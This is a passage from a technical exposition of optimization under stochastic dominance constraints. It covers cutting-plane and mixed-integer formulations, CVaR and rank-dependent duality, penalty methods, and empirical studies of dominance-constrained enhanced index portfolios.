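In the portfolio problem of the previous section, the risky asset pays 0 or 3 and the benchmark pays 0.5 or 1.5. The first round's solution is to invest everything in the risky asset. Its expected shortfall below 0.5 is 0.25, compared with zero for the benchmark. $J$ contains only the bad scenario, so the new inequality is $0.5(0.5 - (1 - x)) \le 0$, which simplifies to $x \le 0.5$. The second round's solution is $x = 0.5$, which satisfies the dominance constraint. The linear program would have needed four extra variables and six inequalities.

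Rudolf and Ruszczyński (2008) and Fábián, Mitra and Roman (2011, *Processing second-order stochastic dominance models using cutting-plane representations*) developed methods of this kind for second-order constraints. According to Sun and colleagues, Rudolf and Ruszczyński find $J$ at one violated threshold and apply it at all of them, while the basic method of Fábián, Mitra and Roman finds a separate $J$ for each threshold. Sun and colleagues add one inequality per round, at the threshold with the largest violation. They also allow nonlinear outcomes by replacing each $G_i$ with its tangent at the current decision.

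On a portfolio of 93 London stocks with 200 daily returns and transaction costs, their method took 1.4 minutes. A method that added an inequality for every threshold took 35.5 minutes and found the same mean return. The extra inequalities explain only part of the difference. Without the tangents, each round was a nonlinear program, which the solver handled slowly. Cuts can also come from quantiles instead of shortfalls. *Inverse cutting plane methods for optimization problems with second-order stochastic dominance constraints* proves that this version also ends after finitely many rounds when the distributions are discrete.

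### Mixing two acceptable options can break first-order dominance

First-order dominance limits the probability of falling short instead of the amount. For a discrete benchmark it requires

$$P(G(x) < y_j) \le P(Y < y_j) \qquad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, M.$$

Thresholds between the benchmark's values again add no constraints, because the benchmark's distribution function is flat there. Each inequality is a chance constraint whose threshold and probability cap both come from the benchmark. A continuous benchmark gives infinitely many of these constraints, which is why Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004) titled their paper on first-order constraints *Semi-Infinite Probabilistic Optimization*.

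Suppose the benchmark pays 0 or 6 with equal probability. Asset $A$ pays 6 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and asset $B$ pays the reverse on the same toss. Each has the same distribution as the benchmark, so each dominates it. An equal mix of the two always pays 3. First-order dominance fails for this mix because it always pays less than 6, while the benchmark does so only half the time. Every other mix fails for the same reason, since a share $a$ of $A$ and $1 - a$ of $B$ pays either $6a$ or $6(1 - a)$, and both are below 6 when $0 < a < 1$. The feasible set therefore consists of two separate points, $a = 0$ and $a = 1$.

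Second-order dominance admits every mix of the two assets because expected shortfalls are convex in the decision. First-order dominance constrains the probabilities of falling short, which are not convex, because a payoff of 3 misses the threshold of 6 just as a payoff of 0 does.

An optimizer that moves in small steps can get stuck in such a feasible set. If $B$ paid 8 on tails instead of 6, holding only $B$ would be best. But an optimizer that started with only $A$ could not reach that portfolio in small steps, because every mix with between 25% and 100% in $A$ is infeasible.

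Choosing at random between $A$ and $B$ is different from holding some of each. If a second coin decides which asset to hold, the resulting distribution function is the average of the two original ones, so dominance of either order is preserved. The same is true when an agent picks one of two policies at random before each episode.

Non-convexity also weakens the duality theory. Dai and colleagues restate a theorem of Dentcheva and Ruszczyński in which the multiplier of a first-order constraint again corresponds to a utility function, which is nondecreasing but need not be concave. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the benchmark has a continuous distribution function. It shows only that an optimal decision satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, which a worse decision may also satisfy.

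The mix of half $A$ and half $B$ fails the dominance constraint only at orders below 2. Dominance of order $r$, for any real number $r \ge 1$, requires $E[(\eta - X)_+^{r-1}]$ to be no larger than the benchmark's value at every threshold $\eta$. At the threshold 6, this is $3^{r-1}$ for the mix and $0.5 \cdot 6^{r-1}$ for the benchmark, so the mix passes exactly when $2^{r-1} \ge 2$, that is, when $r \ge 2$. In general, the outcomes that dominate a given benchmark form a convex set for every order from 2 upward, which Dentcheva and Yi (2025) use in *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport*.

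### Binary variables and the second-order bound

Noyan, Rudolf and Ruszczyński (2006) wrote the first-order constraint with a variable $\beta_{ij}$ for each scenario and threshold:

$$G_i(x) + C\beta_{ij} \ge y_j, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^N p_i \beta_{ij} \le P(Y < y_j), \qquad \beta_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $\beta_{ij} = 0$, the outcome in scenario $i$ must be at least $y_j$. If $\beta_{ij} = 1$, the large constant $C$ removes that requirement. The second inequality limits the total probability of the scenarios in which $\beta_{ij} = 1$.

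Solvers for such mixed-integer programs usually begin by letting the binary variables take fractional values. The resulting linear program gives an upper bound on the best value. The solver then fixes one variable, solves the program with it set to 0 and to 1, and continues in this way, discarding any branch whose bound is below the value of the best solution found so far. The search is fast only if the bounds are tight, and a large $C$ makes them loose. A fractional $\beta_{ij}$ only has to be as large as the shortfall divided by $C$, so the relaxed constraint only limits the expected shortfall below $y_j$ to $C \cdot P(Y < y_j)$. For a benchmark that is 0 or 6 with equal probability and $C = 100$, the limit at the threshold 6 is 50, compared with 3 under second-order dominance.

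Luedtke's first-order formulation does not need $C$. It makes the $\pi_{ij}$ binary, so each scenario is assigned a single benchmark value no higher than its outcome. The total probability of scenarios assigned values below $y_j$ may not exceed the probability that the benchmark is below $y_j$. If the $\pi_{ij}$ are allowed to be fractional, the constraint becomes exactly second-order dominance, which usually gives a much better bound.

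| Formulation | Order | Extra variables | Constraints | Constraints for $N = M = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall variables | Second | $NM$ continuous | $NM + M$ | 1,001,000 |
| Luedtke | Second | $NM$ continuous | $2N + M$ | 3,000 |
| Large constant $C$ | First | $NM$ binary | $NM + M$ | 1,001,000 |
| Luedtke | First | $NM$ binary | $2N + M - 1$ | 2,999 |

Better formulations can make a large difference in practice. *Integer Programming Approaches for Some Non-convex and Stochastic Optimization Problems* reports that strengthened formulations solve large instances of related sample-based chance-constrained problems.

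Another option is to solve the second-order problem instead. Since first-order dominance implies second-order dominance, its optimal value is an upper bound on the first-order one, and if its solution also satisfies the first-order constraint, that solution is optimal for the first-order problem too. Dai and colleagues tried this on eight assets with 22 years of returns, using the equally weighted portfolio as the benchmark. The best mean return was 11.00% under the second-order constraint and 10.65% under the first-order one. The second-order solution was a poor substitute because it violated first-order dominance at 26% of thresholds.

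The eight assets' mean returns average 10.65%, so the benchmark's mean return is also 10.65%. To two decimals, no portfolio that met the first-order constraint had a higher mean return than the benchmark. Faster software would not have helped, because the constraint itself was too strict.

### Higher and fractional orders

For orders above the second, the feasible set is still convex, but checking the constraint only at the benchmark's values is no longer enough. The benchmark's curve is not straight between those values, so a violation can occur between them. Lakshmanan and colleagues instead check the thresholds where the gap between the outcome's curve and the benchmark's has zero slope, since the largest violation must be at one of them. The slope of the gap at one order is a multiple of the gap at the order below, so for third-order dominance these are the thresholds at which the outcome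 and the benchmark have equal expected shortfalls.

These thresholds change with the decision, so the algorithm can't list them in advance. Instead, it treats the threshold as another unknown and uses Newton's method to solve for it together with the portfolio and the multipliers. It then searches the benchmark's range for any remaining violation and adds a constraint there. The same procedure works for fractional orders such as 2.5.

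On the 22-year data, the method found the same second-order portfolio as the linear program, with 3 dominance constraints instead of 506. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the method also has to find the 3 thresholds. Lakshmanan and colleagues report no solution times. Moving to third-order dominance raised the best mean return only from 11.00% to 11.03%.

In another test, with 22 daily returns on five sectors, the highest achievable mean return rose from about 0.30% a day at order 2 to 0.35% at infinite order, which compares only the lowest possible outcomes. The infinite-order portfolio had nearly all the money in one sector. The increase was bound to happen on the data used for the optimization, since a weaker constraint admits more portfolios, but Lakshmanan and colleagues conclude that higher orders lead to better returns.

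### Penalizing the largest excess shortfall

Several methods replace the second-order constraint with a penalty. Let $D(x)$ be the largest amount by which the expected shortfall of $G(x)$ exceeds that of the benchmark at any threshold, or zero if it never does. The problem becomes

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; f(x) - \alpha D(x)$$

for some weight $\alpha > 0$. One of the methods that Sun and colleagues tested in 2013 uses this penalty, and it took 1.0 minute on the portfolio of 93 stocks.

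Dai and colleagues later combined random sampling with essentially the same penalty, setting $\alpha = 1$ by default. Each step of their algorithm, light-SD, draws a batch of outcomes and benchmark values and finds the thresholds at which the current decision's shortfall is too large. It then changes the decision slightly in the direction that most increases the objective minus the average shortfall at those thresholds. The violated thresholds determine the utility function directly, so the algorithm does not have to search for one. Light-SD's memory use grows in proportion to the batch size $N$, while the linear program has about $N^2$ variables.

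In the Light-SD tests, the linear and mixed-integer programs could use at most 512 samples to finish within an hour. Light-SD needed about 10,000 steps with batches of 512. On portfolios of up to 100 NASDAQ stocks, it violated second-order dominance at almost no thresholds in most runs. For first-order constraints, it replaces the jump at each threshold with a smooth curve. On the eight-asset problem, the smoothed version came within 0.2% of the best mean return but still violated dominance at 5% of thresholds. The convergence theorem covers only second-order constraints, and it guarantees reaching the best value of the penalized problem, which may differ from that of the constrained one.

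Dentcheva and Yi proved that $D(x)$ is also a transport distance, the least probability-weighted distance that the outcomes of $G(x)$ must move for their distribution to dominate the benchmark. For example, the all-risky portfolio pays 0 or 3 against a benchmark of 0.5 or 1.5. Raising the payoff of 0 to 0.5 is enough, and since that payoff has probability one half, the distance is 0.25. Their algorithm approximates both $f$ and $D$ by the tangents collected so far, solves the approximate problem, and adds new tangents at the solution, repeating these steps until the approximation is exact there.

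They tested it on a disaster-relief problem with two supply centres, three target areas and 2,700 scenarios for demand and damaged routes. They minimized the expected cost, and the benchmark was a cost distribution with a mean of 3,063.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Expected cost | Distance to dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,837 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 2,868 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 2,894 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2,948 | 0 |

With $\alpha = 50$, the algorithm took 32 seconds and found the same solution as a cutting-plane method that enforced the constraint.

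Dentcheva and Yi state that setting $\alpha$ to the steepest slope of $f$ is enough if some decision satisfies the constraint, but the small portfolio problem is a counterexample. The mean rises by 0.5 per unit of $x$, so their rule gives $\alpha = 0.5$. Above $x = 0.5$, the distance also rises by 0.5 per unit, so the penalty rises by only 0.25, half the gain in the mean, and the optimizer puts everything into the risky asset. For this problem $\alpha$ must exceed 1, the smallest total Lagrange multiplier. Since that multiplier grows with the prize, any fixed $\alpha$ fails once the prize is large enough.

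Dentcheva and Yi also suggest raising $\alpha$ until the solution satisfies the constraint. If no decision satisfies it, the distance approaches its smallest achievable value. In a version of the relief problem with an unattainable benchmark, a weight of 5 reduced the distance from 79.7 to 45.2 but raised the expected cost from 2,837 to 2,923, above the benchmark's mean of 2,878.

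## The quantile form of the constraint and its link to CVaR

The second-order constraint can also be stated without thresholds. For every fraction $p$, the worst $p$ of outcomes must average at least as much under the decision as under the benchmark. Each inequality is a limit on CVaR, and the Lagrange multiplier becomes a set of weights on ranks, from the worst outcome to the best, instead of a utility function.

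### From shortfalls to averages of the worst outcomes

The integrated quantile function of $X$ is

$$L_X(p) = \int_0^p Q_X(t)\,dt.$$

The graph of the integrated quantile function is the absolute Lorenz curve. It starts at 0, ends at $E[X]$, and is convex because quantiles rise with $p$. If some outcomes are negative, it dips below zero at first. Economists who study inequality divide the curve for incomes by the mean income, which gives the share of all income that goes to the poorest fraction $p$ of people.

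Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, proved that $X$ dominates $Y$ in the second order exactly when $L_X(p) \ge L_Y(p)$ for every $p$ from 0 to 1. The proof rests on one inequality. A quantile taken at a uniformly random level has the same distribution as $X$, so for any threshold $\eta$ and level $p$

$$p\eta - L_X(p) = \int_0^p \big(\eta - Q_X(t)\big)\,dt \;\le\; \int_0^1 \big(\eta - Q_X(t)\big)_+\,dt = E[(\eta - X)_+].$$

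The two sides are equal when $\eta$ is the quantile at level $p$, because the quantiles below that level are then at most $\eta$ and those above it are at least $\eta$. For $0 < p < 1$, it follows that

$$L_X(p) = \max_\eta \big\{ p\eta - E[(\eta - X)_+] \big\}, \qquad E[(\eta - X)_+] = \max_p \big\{ p\eta - L_X(p) \big\}.$$

If $X$ has the smaller shortfall at every threshold, then by the first formula it has the higher Lorenz curve at every level. The second formula gives the converse.

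Dividing the curve by the level gives the average of the worst $p$ share of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(X) = \frac{L_X(p)}{p}.$$

For a coin toss that pays 0 or 6, the worst 60% of outcomes consists of all the zeros and a fifth of the sixes, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.6}$ is $0.1 \times 6 / 0.6 = 1$. SSD holds exactly when $X$'s CVaR is at least as high as $Y$'s at every level. (Finance papers usually apply CVaR to losses, which reverses the inequalities.) At level 1 this condition compares the means, and as the level approaches 0 it compares the lowest outcomes, which gives the two necessary conditions from the first section.

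### The partial-sums test

With $n$ equally likely outcomes, $L_X(k/n)$ is the sum of the $k$ smallest outcomes divided by $n$. Suppose the benchmark $Y$ takes the values 0, 2, 4 and 10 in four equally likely scenarios, while option $X$ takes the values 5, 1, 10 and 1, and option $Z$ takes the values 0, 1, 9 and 20. We compare each option with $Y$ by sorting the outcomes in each list from smallest to largest and taking running sums.

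| Level $p$ | Sum for $Y$ | Sum for $X$ | Sum for $Z$ | CVaR of $Y$ | CVaR of $X$ | CVaR of $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 30 | 4 | 4.25 | 7.5 |

$X$ dominates the benchmark in the second order because none of its sums is smaller than the benchmark's. It does not dominate in the first order because its second-smallest payoff is 1 and the benchmark's is 2. $Z$ fails at level 0.5, although its mean is almost twice the benchmark's. Four comparisons are enough because all three curves are straight lines between these levels.

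The test depends on equal probabilities, and Dentcheva and Ruszczyński describe the quantile form as numerically tractable in that case. With unequal probabilities, the constraint must be checked at the levels where the slope of the decision's curve $L_X$ changes. Between two such levels, $L_X$ is straight and the convex $L_Y$ lies on or below its chord, so if the constraint holds at both ends, it also holds in between. But these levels can move whenever the decision changes. The shortfall form avoids this problem because it only has to be checked at the benchmark's values, which are known in advance.

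Checking CVaR only at the benchmark's cumulative probabilities can miss a violation of the dominance constraint. Let the benchmark $Y$ pay 0 or 6 with equal probability, and let $X$ pay −4 with probability 0.25, 4 with probability 0.25 and 6 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 0 at level 0.5 and 3 at level 1. But at level 0.25, $X$ has a CVaR of −4 and $Y$ has a CVaR of 0, so $X$ violates the constraint.

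### Prices on levels become weights on ranks

To find the dual, put a nonnegative price $\nu$ on each level, just as the earlier construction put prices on thresholds. The quantile at $t$ enters $L_X(p)$ for every level $p \ge t$, so

$$\int_0^1 L_X(p)\,\nu(dp) = \int_0^1 Q_X(t)\,\varphi(t)\,dt, \qquad \varphi(t) = \nu([t, 1]).$$

The weight $\varphi(t)$ is the total price on levels at or above $t$, so it never increases as outcomes get better. Adding up the weights gives a function $w(p) = \int_0^p \varphi(t)\,dt$, which is nondecreasing and concave. The Lagrangian becomes

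$$f(x) + \int_0^1 Q_{G(x)}(p)\,dw(p) - \int_0^1 Q_Y(p)\,dw(p).$$

Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice (1987), a special case of a theory John Quiggin published in 1982, uses these integrals to value a gamble. A person with these preferences counts every unit of payoff the same but gives some ranks more weight than their probability. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński call $w$ a rank-dependent utility function. They proved that it is the multiplier of the quantile constraint, and that SSD holds exactly when every nondecreasing, concave $w$ values $X$ at least as highly as $Y$.

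Expected utility theory and Yaari's dual theory have different independence axioms. The expected utility axiom, which the constrained rule violated earlier, requires consistent choices when options are mixed by lottery. Yaari's axiom instead applies when payoffs of the same rank are averaged, the worst of one option with the worst of another and so on upward. *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2012) derives both theories by applying a separation theorem for convex sets and then writing the resulting linear function as an integral.

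They also point out that the theories treat risk aversion differently. In expected utility theory, someone who always prefers the mean of a gamble to the gamble itself has a concave utility function, and so also welcomes any partial averaging of outcomes. In the dual theory, preferring the mean only requires $w(p) \ge p$. Suppose the weights on four equally likely ranks, from worst to best, are 0.6, 0, 0.3 and 0.1. The payoffs 0, 0, 4, 4 are then worth 1.6, less than their mean of 2. Averaging the two middle payoffs gives 0, 2, 2, 4, which is less risky but worth only 1.0. This cannot happen if $w$ is concave, because the weights then never rise from one rank to the next. Weights built from prices on levels always satisfy this condition.

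### The two duals on one portfolio

In the earlier portfolio problem, a share $x$ in the risky asset paid $1 - x$ or $1 + 2x$, the benchmark paid 0.5 or 1.5, and the best share was 0.5. At level 0.5 the quantile constraint reads $0.5(1 - x) \ge 0.25$, which again gives $x \le 0.5$. A price of 1 on that level offsets the gain in the mean. The weights, including the weight of 1 that the mean gives to every rank, are then 2 on the worse half of outcomes and 1 on the better half, and the objective is

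$$2 \cdot 0.5(1 - x) + 1 \cdot 0.5(1 + 2x) = 1.5.$$

The value is the same for every share from 0 to 1, so the rank weights rule out no shares, whereas the implied utility function $\min(t - 0.5, 0)$ ruled out those below 0.5. When the payoffs keep their order, the objective with rank weights is linear in $x$, so either one extreme is optimal or all shares are equally good. The interior solution therefore comes from the constraint, not from the implied preference.

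| | Shortfall form | Quantile form |
|---|---|---|
| Prices apply to | thresholds | levels |
| Multiplier | a utility function over outcomes | a weighting of ranks |
| Dual leaves unchanged | probabilities | payoffs |
| Finite test uses | the benchmark's values | levels $k/n$, if outcomes are equally likely |

The same constraint can therefore represent an unknown utility function or an unknown weighting of ranks, and we can't tell which from the options chosen. *(U,V)-ordering and a duality theorem for risk aversion and Lorenz-type orderings* (Giovagnoli and Wynn, 2011) generalizes the equivalence to comparisons that distort both outcomes and ranks. The equivalence doesn't extend to third-order dominance in the obvious way, because integrating the shortfall and Lorenz curves once more produces two different relations.

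Like the implied utility function, the weights depend on the available assets. If the risky asset pays 0 or $R$, the multiplier on level 0.5 must be $R - 2$, which is also the smallest possible sum of the multipliers on the thresholds.

The constrained rule is also inconsistent under the dual theory. In the earlier example, option $A$ pays 0.5 or 2 with equal chance, and option $B$ pays 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise. The rule selects $A$ because $B$ fails the constraint. Averaging each payoff with a certain 2 changes $A$'s payoffs to 1.25 or 2 and $B$'s to 1.25 or 6. Both options then dominate the benchmark, so the rule selects $B$ for its higher mean. Yaari's axiom forbids this reversal, just as the ordinary independence axiom forbade the earlier one.

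### Spectral and coherent risk measures

If the weights $\varphi$ add up to 1, the weighted average of quantiles is a spectral risk measure, up to a change of sign. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced these measures and determined which weights make them coherent. Coherence means that adding a fixed amount of cash lowers the risk by that amount, doubling a position doubles its risk, a position that never pays less than another is no riskier, and the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

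A single quantile violates the last requirement. In the earlier example of two assets that pay 0 or 6 on opposite sides of a coin, the quantile at level 0.6 is 6 for each asset but 3 for an equal mix, so diversifying appears to make things worse. $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.6}$ instead rises from 1 for each asset to 3 for the mix.

Subtracting Gini's mean difference, a standard measure of inequality, from the mean gives a simple spectral measure. It equals the expected value of the worse of two independent draws, and its weights fall steadily from 2 at the lowest rank to 0 at the highest. In the four-scenario example, the benchmark scores 2, $X$ about 2.3 and $Z$ 3.25. $Z$ scores highest without dominating the benchmark, so one spectral measure cannot replace the whole constraint. The measure can still be a useful objective, because Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that, under mild conditions on the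 available set, no available option strictly dominates one that maximizes it. Maximizing CVaR at one level lacks that guarantee when there are ties. For example, CVaR at level 0.5 is the same for payoffs of 0, 2, 4, 10 and payoffs of 1, 1, 4, 10, although the second list dominates the first.

Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński use this in their 2025 paper to state the duality theorem for levels in an interval $J$ that excludes 0. Under the usual convexity assumptions and a strict-feasibility condition, an optimal $\hat{x}$ also maximizes

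$$f(x) + \kappa \int_J \mathrm{CVaR}_p(G(x))\,\mu(dp)$$

for some constant $\kappa \ge 0$ and some probability measure $\mu$ on $J$, and this mixture of CVaRs has the same value for $G(\hat{x})$ as for $Y$ whenever $\kappa > 0$. In the portfolio problem, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ can put all its weight on level 0.5. Many practitioners already maximize a mean plus a multiple of CVaR, after choosing the multiple and the level themselves. Under a dominance constraint, the benchmark and the available options determine both. *Duality between coherent risk measures and stochastic dominance constraints in risk-averse optimization* (2008) derives this kind of mean–risk model as the dual of a dominance-constrained problem.

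The 2025 paper adds a version of the condition that uses only slopes at the solution. This version relies on $\mathrm{CVaR}_p(X)$ being the lowest mean that $X$ can have when the scenarios are reweighted, with each probability multiplied by at most $1/p$. In the portfolio problem at level 0.5, the worst-case reweighting doubles the probability of the bad scenario and drops the good one. Moving capital into the risky asset then lowers the reweighted mean by 1 per unit of $x$. Multiplied by $\kappa = 0.5$, that loss cancels the gain of 0.5 in the ordinary mean, as the condition requires. For a large problem, the same calculation shows which scenarios limit the solution, and by how much.

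### Enforcing only some of the levels

All Lorenz curves start at 0, so no decision can satisfy the constraint strictly at level 0. With $n$ equally likely scenarios this does no harm, because the curves are linear from 0 to $1/n$ and the constraint at $1/n$ therefore implies it at every lower level. In the portfolio problem, it is enough to impose the constraint at levels from 0.5 upward. A risky share of 0.25 leaves a gap of 0.125 at all of these levels, which bounds the total Lagrange multiplier by $(1.25 - 1.125)/0.125 = 1$, the value found above. The shortfall form gives no such bound, because no decision can satisfy it strictly at the benchmark's lowest value.

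Enforcing the constraint at only a few levels generally weakens it, because a decision can pass at those levels and fail at others. The remaining protection depends mostly on the lowest enforced level, $p_0$. CVaR never falls as the level rises, so if a decision passes at one level, its CVaR at every higher level is at least the benchmark's CVaR at the level it passed. Any violation between neighbouring enforced levels is therefore no larger than the change in the benchmark's CVaR between them, which shrinks as the grid gets finer.

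Below $p_0$ there is no such limit. With the earlier benchmark of 0.5 or 1.5 and every level from 0.1 to 1 enforced, an option that pays −13 with probability 0.01 and 2 otherwise passes, because its worst tenth still averages 0.5. If the bad outcome has a probability of one in a million, it can be as low as about −150,000. Raising the payoff of 2 would allow still larger losses, so a large enough ordinary gain can offset a rare loss of any size. To prevent this, the lowest level must be no higher than the probability of the rarest loss that the user wants to exclude. For example, enforcing level 0.01 rules out the option that pays −13, because its CVaR at that level is −13.

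## Portfolios that must dominate a market index

Researchers have tested dominance constraints on stock-market data for about twenty years, mostly in enhanced indexing. An ordinary index fund copies an index such as the S&P 500, while an enhanced index fund tries to earn more than the index without taking worse risks. A second-order dominance constraint makes that risk requirement precise.

Let $r_t(x)$ be the return that portfolio $x$ would have earned on past day $t$, and let $y_t$ be the index's return on that day. Subscripts in square brackets sort the returns from worst to best. The problem is

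$$\max_x \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{j} r_{[k]}(x) \ge \sum_{k=1}^{j} y_{[k]} \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, T,$$

where the weights in $x$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. This is the partial-sums test from the previous section, with each past day treated as an equally likely picture of the next one. It can be written as a linear program.

The objective can also be to maximize the margin of dominance rather than the mean. Zverovich, Mitra and Fábián (2013), in *A Solver for Problems with Second-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, describe two ways to do this. One, from Roman, Darby-Dowman and Mitra, maximizes the smallest gap between the portfolio's tail sums and the index's. The other, from Fábián and colleagues, maximizes the riskless return that could be added to the index while the portfolio still dominates the total.

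The earlier example with cash and one risky asset shows how the two objectives differ. A portfolio with a share $x$ in the risky asset pays $1 - x$ or $1 + 2x$, and the benchmark pays 0.5 or 1.5. Maximizing the mean gives a share of 0.5, which pays 0.5 or 2, so the lower payoff only equals the benchmark's. Maximizing the riskless addition gives a share of one third, which pays 0.67 or 1.67, or 0.17 more than the benchmark in both cases. The mean falls from 1.25 to 1.17, but the portfolio now satisfies the constraint with slack.

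### The first experiment and its four benchmarks

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński introduced the mean-maximizing model to finance in *Portfolio optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (2006). They used 719 assets and 616 weekly returns from spring 1990 to spring 2002. Their four benchmarks were equally weighted portfolios of the 26, 54, 82 and 200 assets with the highest average returns over those years. Nobody could have known in 1990 which assets these would be, so the experiment compares benchmarks and does not measure investment performance.

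The implied utility function depended heavily on the benchmark. With the 26-asset benchmark, the function was linear over almost the whole range of returns, with an extra penalty only for very negative ones. The 200-asset benchmark produced a steeper penalty over a much broader range, and the function was curved even where returns were positive. A widely diversified benchmark has fewer bad weeks, so a portfolio of a few fast-growing assets would violate the constraint at many thresholds. An investor who picks a concentrated benchmark therefore gets little protection from the constraint, and may not realize it.

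### Performance on later data

Before the 2010s, most studies tested dominance portfolios on the same data used to choose them, as Hodder, Jackwerth and Kolokolova observed in *Improved Portfolio Choice using Second order Stochastic Dominance* (2014). Later studies use a rolling window. Researchers choose a portfolio from recent returns, hold it for a fixed period, record the result, and move the window forward.

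Cesarone and Puerto (2024), in *New approximate stochastic dominance approaches for Enhanced Indexation models*, tested portfolio strategies on daily prices from October 2006 to December 2020. They chose each portfolio using 125 trading days of data and held it for 20. One strategy was a model that Roman, Mitra and Zverovich published in 2013, which maximizes the smallest difference between the portfolio's CVaR and the index's. Cesarone and Puerto compared it with several portfolios from the mean–variance family, including the minimum-variance portfolio.

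| Market | Portfolio | Mean daily return | Standard deviation | Largest fall from a peak | Turnover per rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100 | Dominance | 0.049% | 1.30% | 47% | 1.00 |
| FTSE 100 | Minimum variance | 0.036% | 0.93% | 38% | 0.58 |
| FTSE 100 | Index | 0.008% | 1.2% | 48% | |
| NASDAQ 100 | Dominance | 0.077% | 1.42% | 40% | 0.92 |
| NASDAQ 100 | Minimum variance | 0.047% | 1.00% | 35% | 0.44 |

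On the FTSE 100, the dominance portfolio had a much higher mean return than the index, and its advantage in return per unit of risk was statistically significant. But the index was easy to beat. The minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores the index, also did much better than it and had a slightly higher return per unit of risk than the dominance portfolio. The comparison may also overstate every strategy's advantage, since the 80 available stocks seem to be those with prices for the whole period, whereas the index also held companies that later dropped out.

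The dominance portfolio's advantage over the index was not significant for the NASDAQ 100 or the S&P 500. For the S&P 500, the advantage was less than 0.009 percentage points a day, and turnover was 1.12 per rebalancing, which means replacing more than half the portfolio every month. A trading cost of 0.16% of the value traded would have eliminated the gain.

Cesarone and Puerto's own method maximizes the sum of several of the smallest CVaR margins instead of only the smallest. Using the smallest 5% of margins raised the mean daily return on the FTSE 100 to 0.054% but made almost no difference on the NASDAQ 100. Using 75% or more of the margins made the portfolios behave much like the minimum-variance portfolio.

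Kolokolova, Le Courtois and Xu (2022), in *Is the Index Efficient?*, similarly found that most of 17 stock indices were inefficient by second-order stochastic dominance relative to their own industry components over the long run. Trading rules based on past dominance helped risk-averse investors most in European and developing markets, but had no consistent advantage over the S&P 100 or the Nikkei 225.

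The longest test, in Peng Xu's *Testing out-of-sample portfolio performance using second-order stochastic dominance constrained optimization approach* (2024), covers 1927 to 2017. It combined 49 US industry portfolios and used an index of all listed US stocks as the benchmark. Each combined portfolio was based on 12 months of daily returns and held for one month, for a total of 1,080 holding periods. The standard model, which maximizes mean return under the dominance constraint, produced portfolios that beat the index by an average of 5.9 percentage points a year. Maximizing the margin of dominance instead gave smaller gains.

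Momentum, the tendency of assets that have recently done well to keep doing well for a while, may explain part of the 5.9 points. Picking industries that did well over the past year and holding them for a month is close to a textbook momentum strategy, with or without a dominance constraint.

### Why the dominance does not last

Every portfolio in Peng Xu's standard model dominated the index over the 12 months used to choose that portfolio. Only 14.5% of them also dominated the index in the following month.

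Part of the explanation is that the optimizer raises the mean until at least one of the inequalities holds with equality, unless it can put everything into the asset with the highest mean. Where the portfolio only just matches the index on past data, a small change in either distribution can violate the constraint. Peng Xu also required dominance to survive a shift of probability toward any single past day. When more than about 10% of the total probability could shift, no portfolio met this requirement even on past data.

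The optimizer also puts more weight on assets whose past returns were high by chance. Over the full 91 years, the industries' mean returns ranged from 0.032% to 0.075% a day. A typical industry's daily return has a standard deviation of about 1.5%, so a mean estimated from 250 days has a standard error of roughly 0.095 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest long-run means. Much of a high one-year mean is therefore noise that does not persist into the holding period.

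The test is hard to pass, however. A month has about 21 trading days, and for every k from 1 to 21, the sum of the portfolio's k worst daily returns must be at least as high as the index's. If the portfolio and the index drew their daily returns independently from the same continuous distribution, the portfolio would dominate the index in the first order in only 1 month out of 22. Second-order dominance would be more common, but by symmetry it could hold in at most half of the months. A figure of 14.5% is thus compatible with a portfolio that is no worse than the index. Still, an investor who expected the constraint to guarantee dominance in the next month would usually be wrong.

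Crashes are a more serious problem. The dominance portfolio on the FTSE 100 fell by 47% from its peak, about as much as the index. A window of 125 calm days contains no crash, so the program assigns crashes a probability of zero, and none of its constraints limits the portfolio's losses in a crash.

### A handful of assets

The portfolios in the 1927–2017 test held 5.1 of the 49 industries on average. The number is this small because of the geometry of linear programs. If the weights only had to add up to 1, the best portfolio would be a single asset. Each binding dominance inequality, once written as a linear cut, allows at most one more, so a portfolio of five industries needs at least four binding cuts. The constraint requires only enough diversification to match the index's bad days, and on past data a few assets often suffice.

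Some funds could not hold such portfolios, and *Subset second-order stochastic dominance for enhanced indexation* (2024) enforces diversification separately through sector constraints. In *Enhanced indexation using both equity assets and index options*, Valle and Beasley (2025) instead widen the choice of assets by adding index options, which can pay off when the market falls. Options expire, so they lack the long price history that shares have. The paper therefore fixes a rule for buying, rolling over and selling options, and treats the rule's returns as those of an artificial asset. In tests on S&P 500 data from 2017 to 2025, adjusted for changes in the index's membership, adding options improved out-of-sample performance, whether the rest of the portfolio was in shares or in a fund that tracks the index.

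### Markowitz dominance: risk-seeking in gains

Second-order dominance assumes that investors are risk-averse everywhere. Harry Markowitz suggested in 1952 that many people are risk-averse about losses but risk-seeking about gains, measured from some reference point $r$. Their utility function is concave below $r$ and convex above it. Markowitz dominance requires every investor of this kind to weakly prefer $X$ to $Y$, which amounts to two sets of inequalities:

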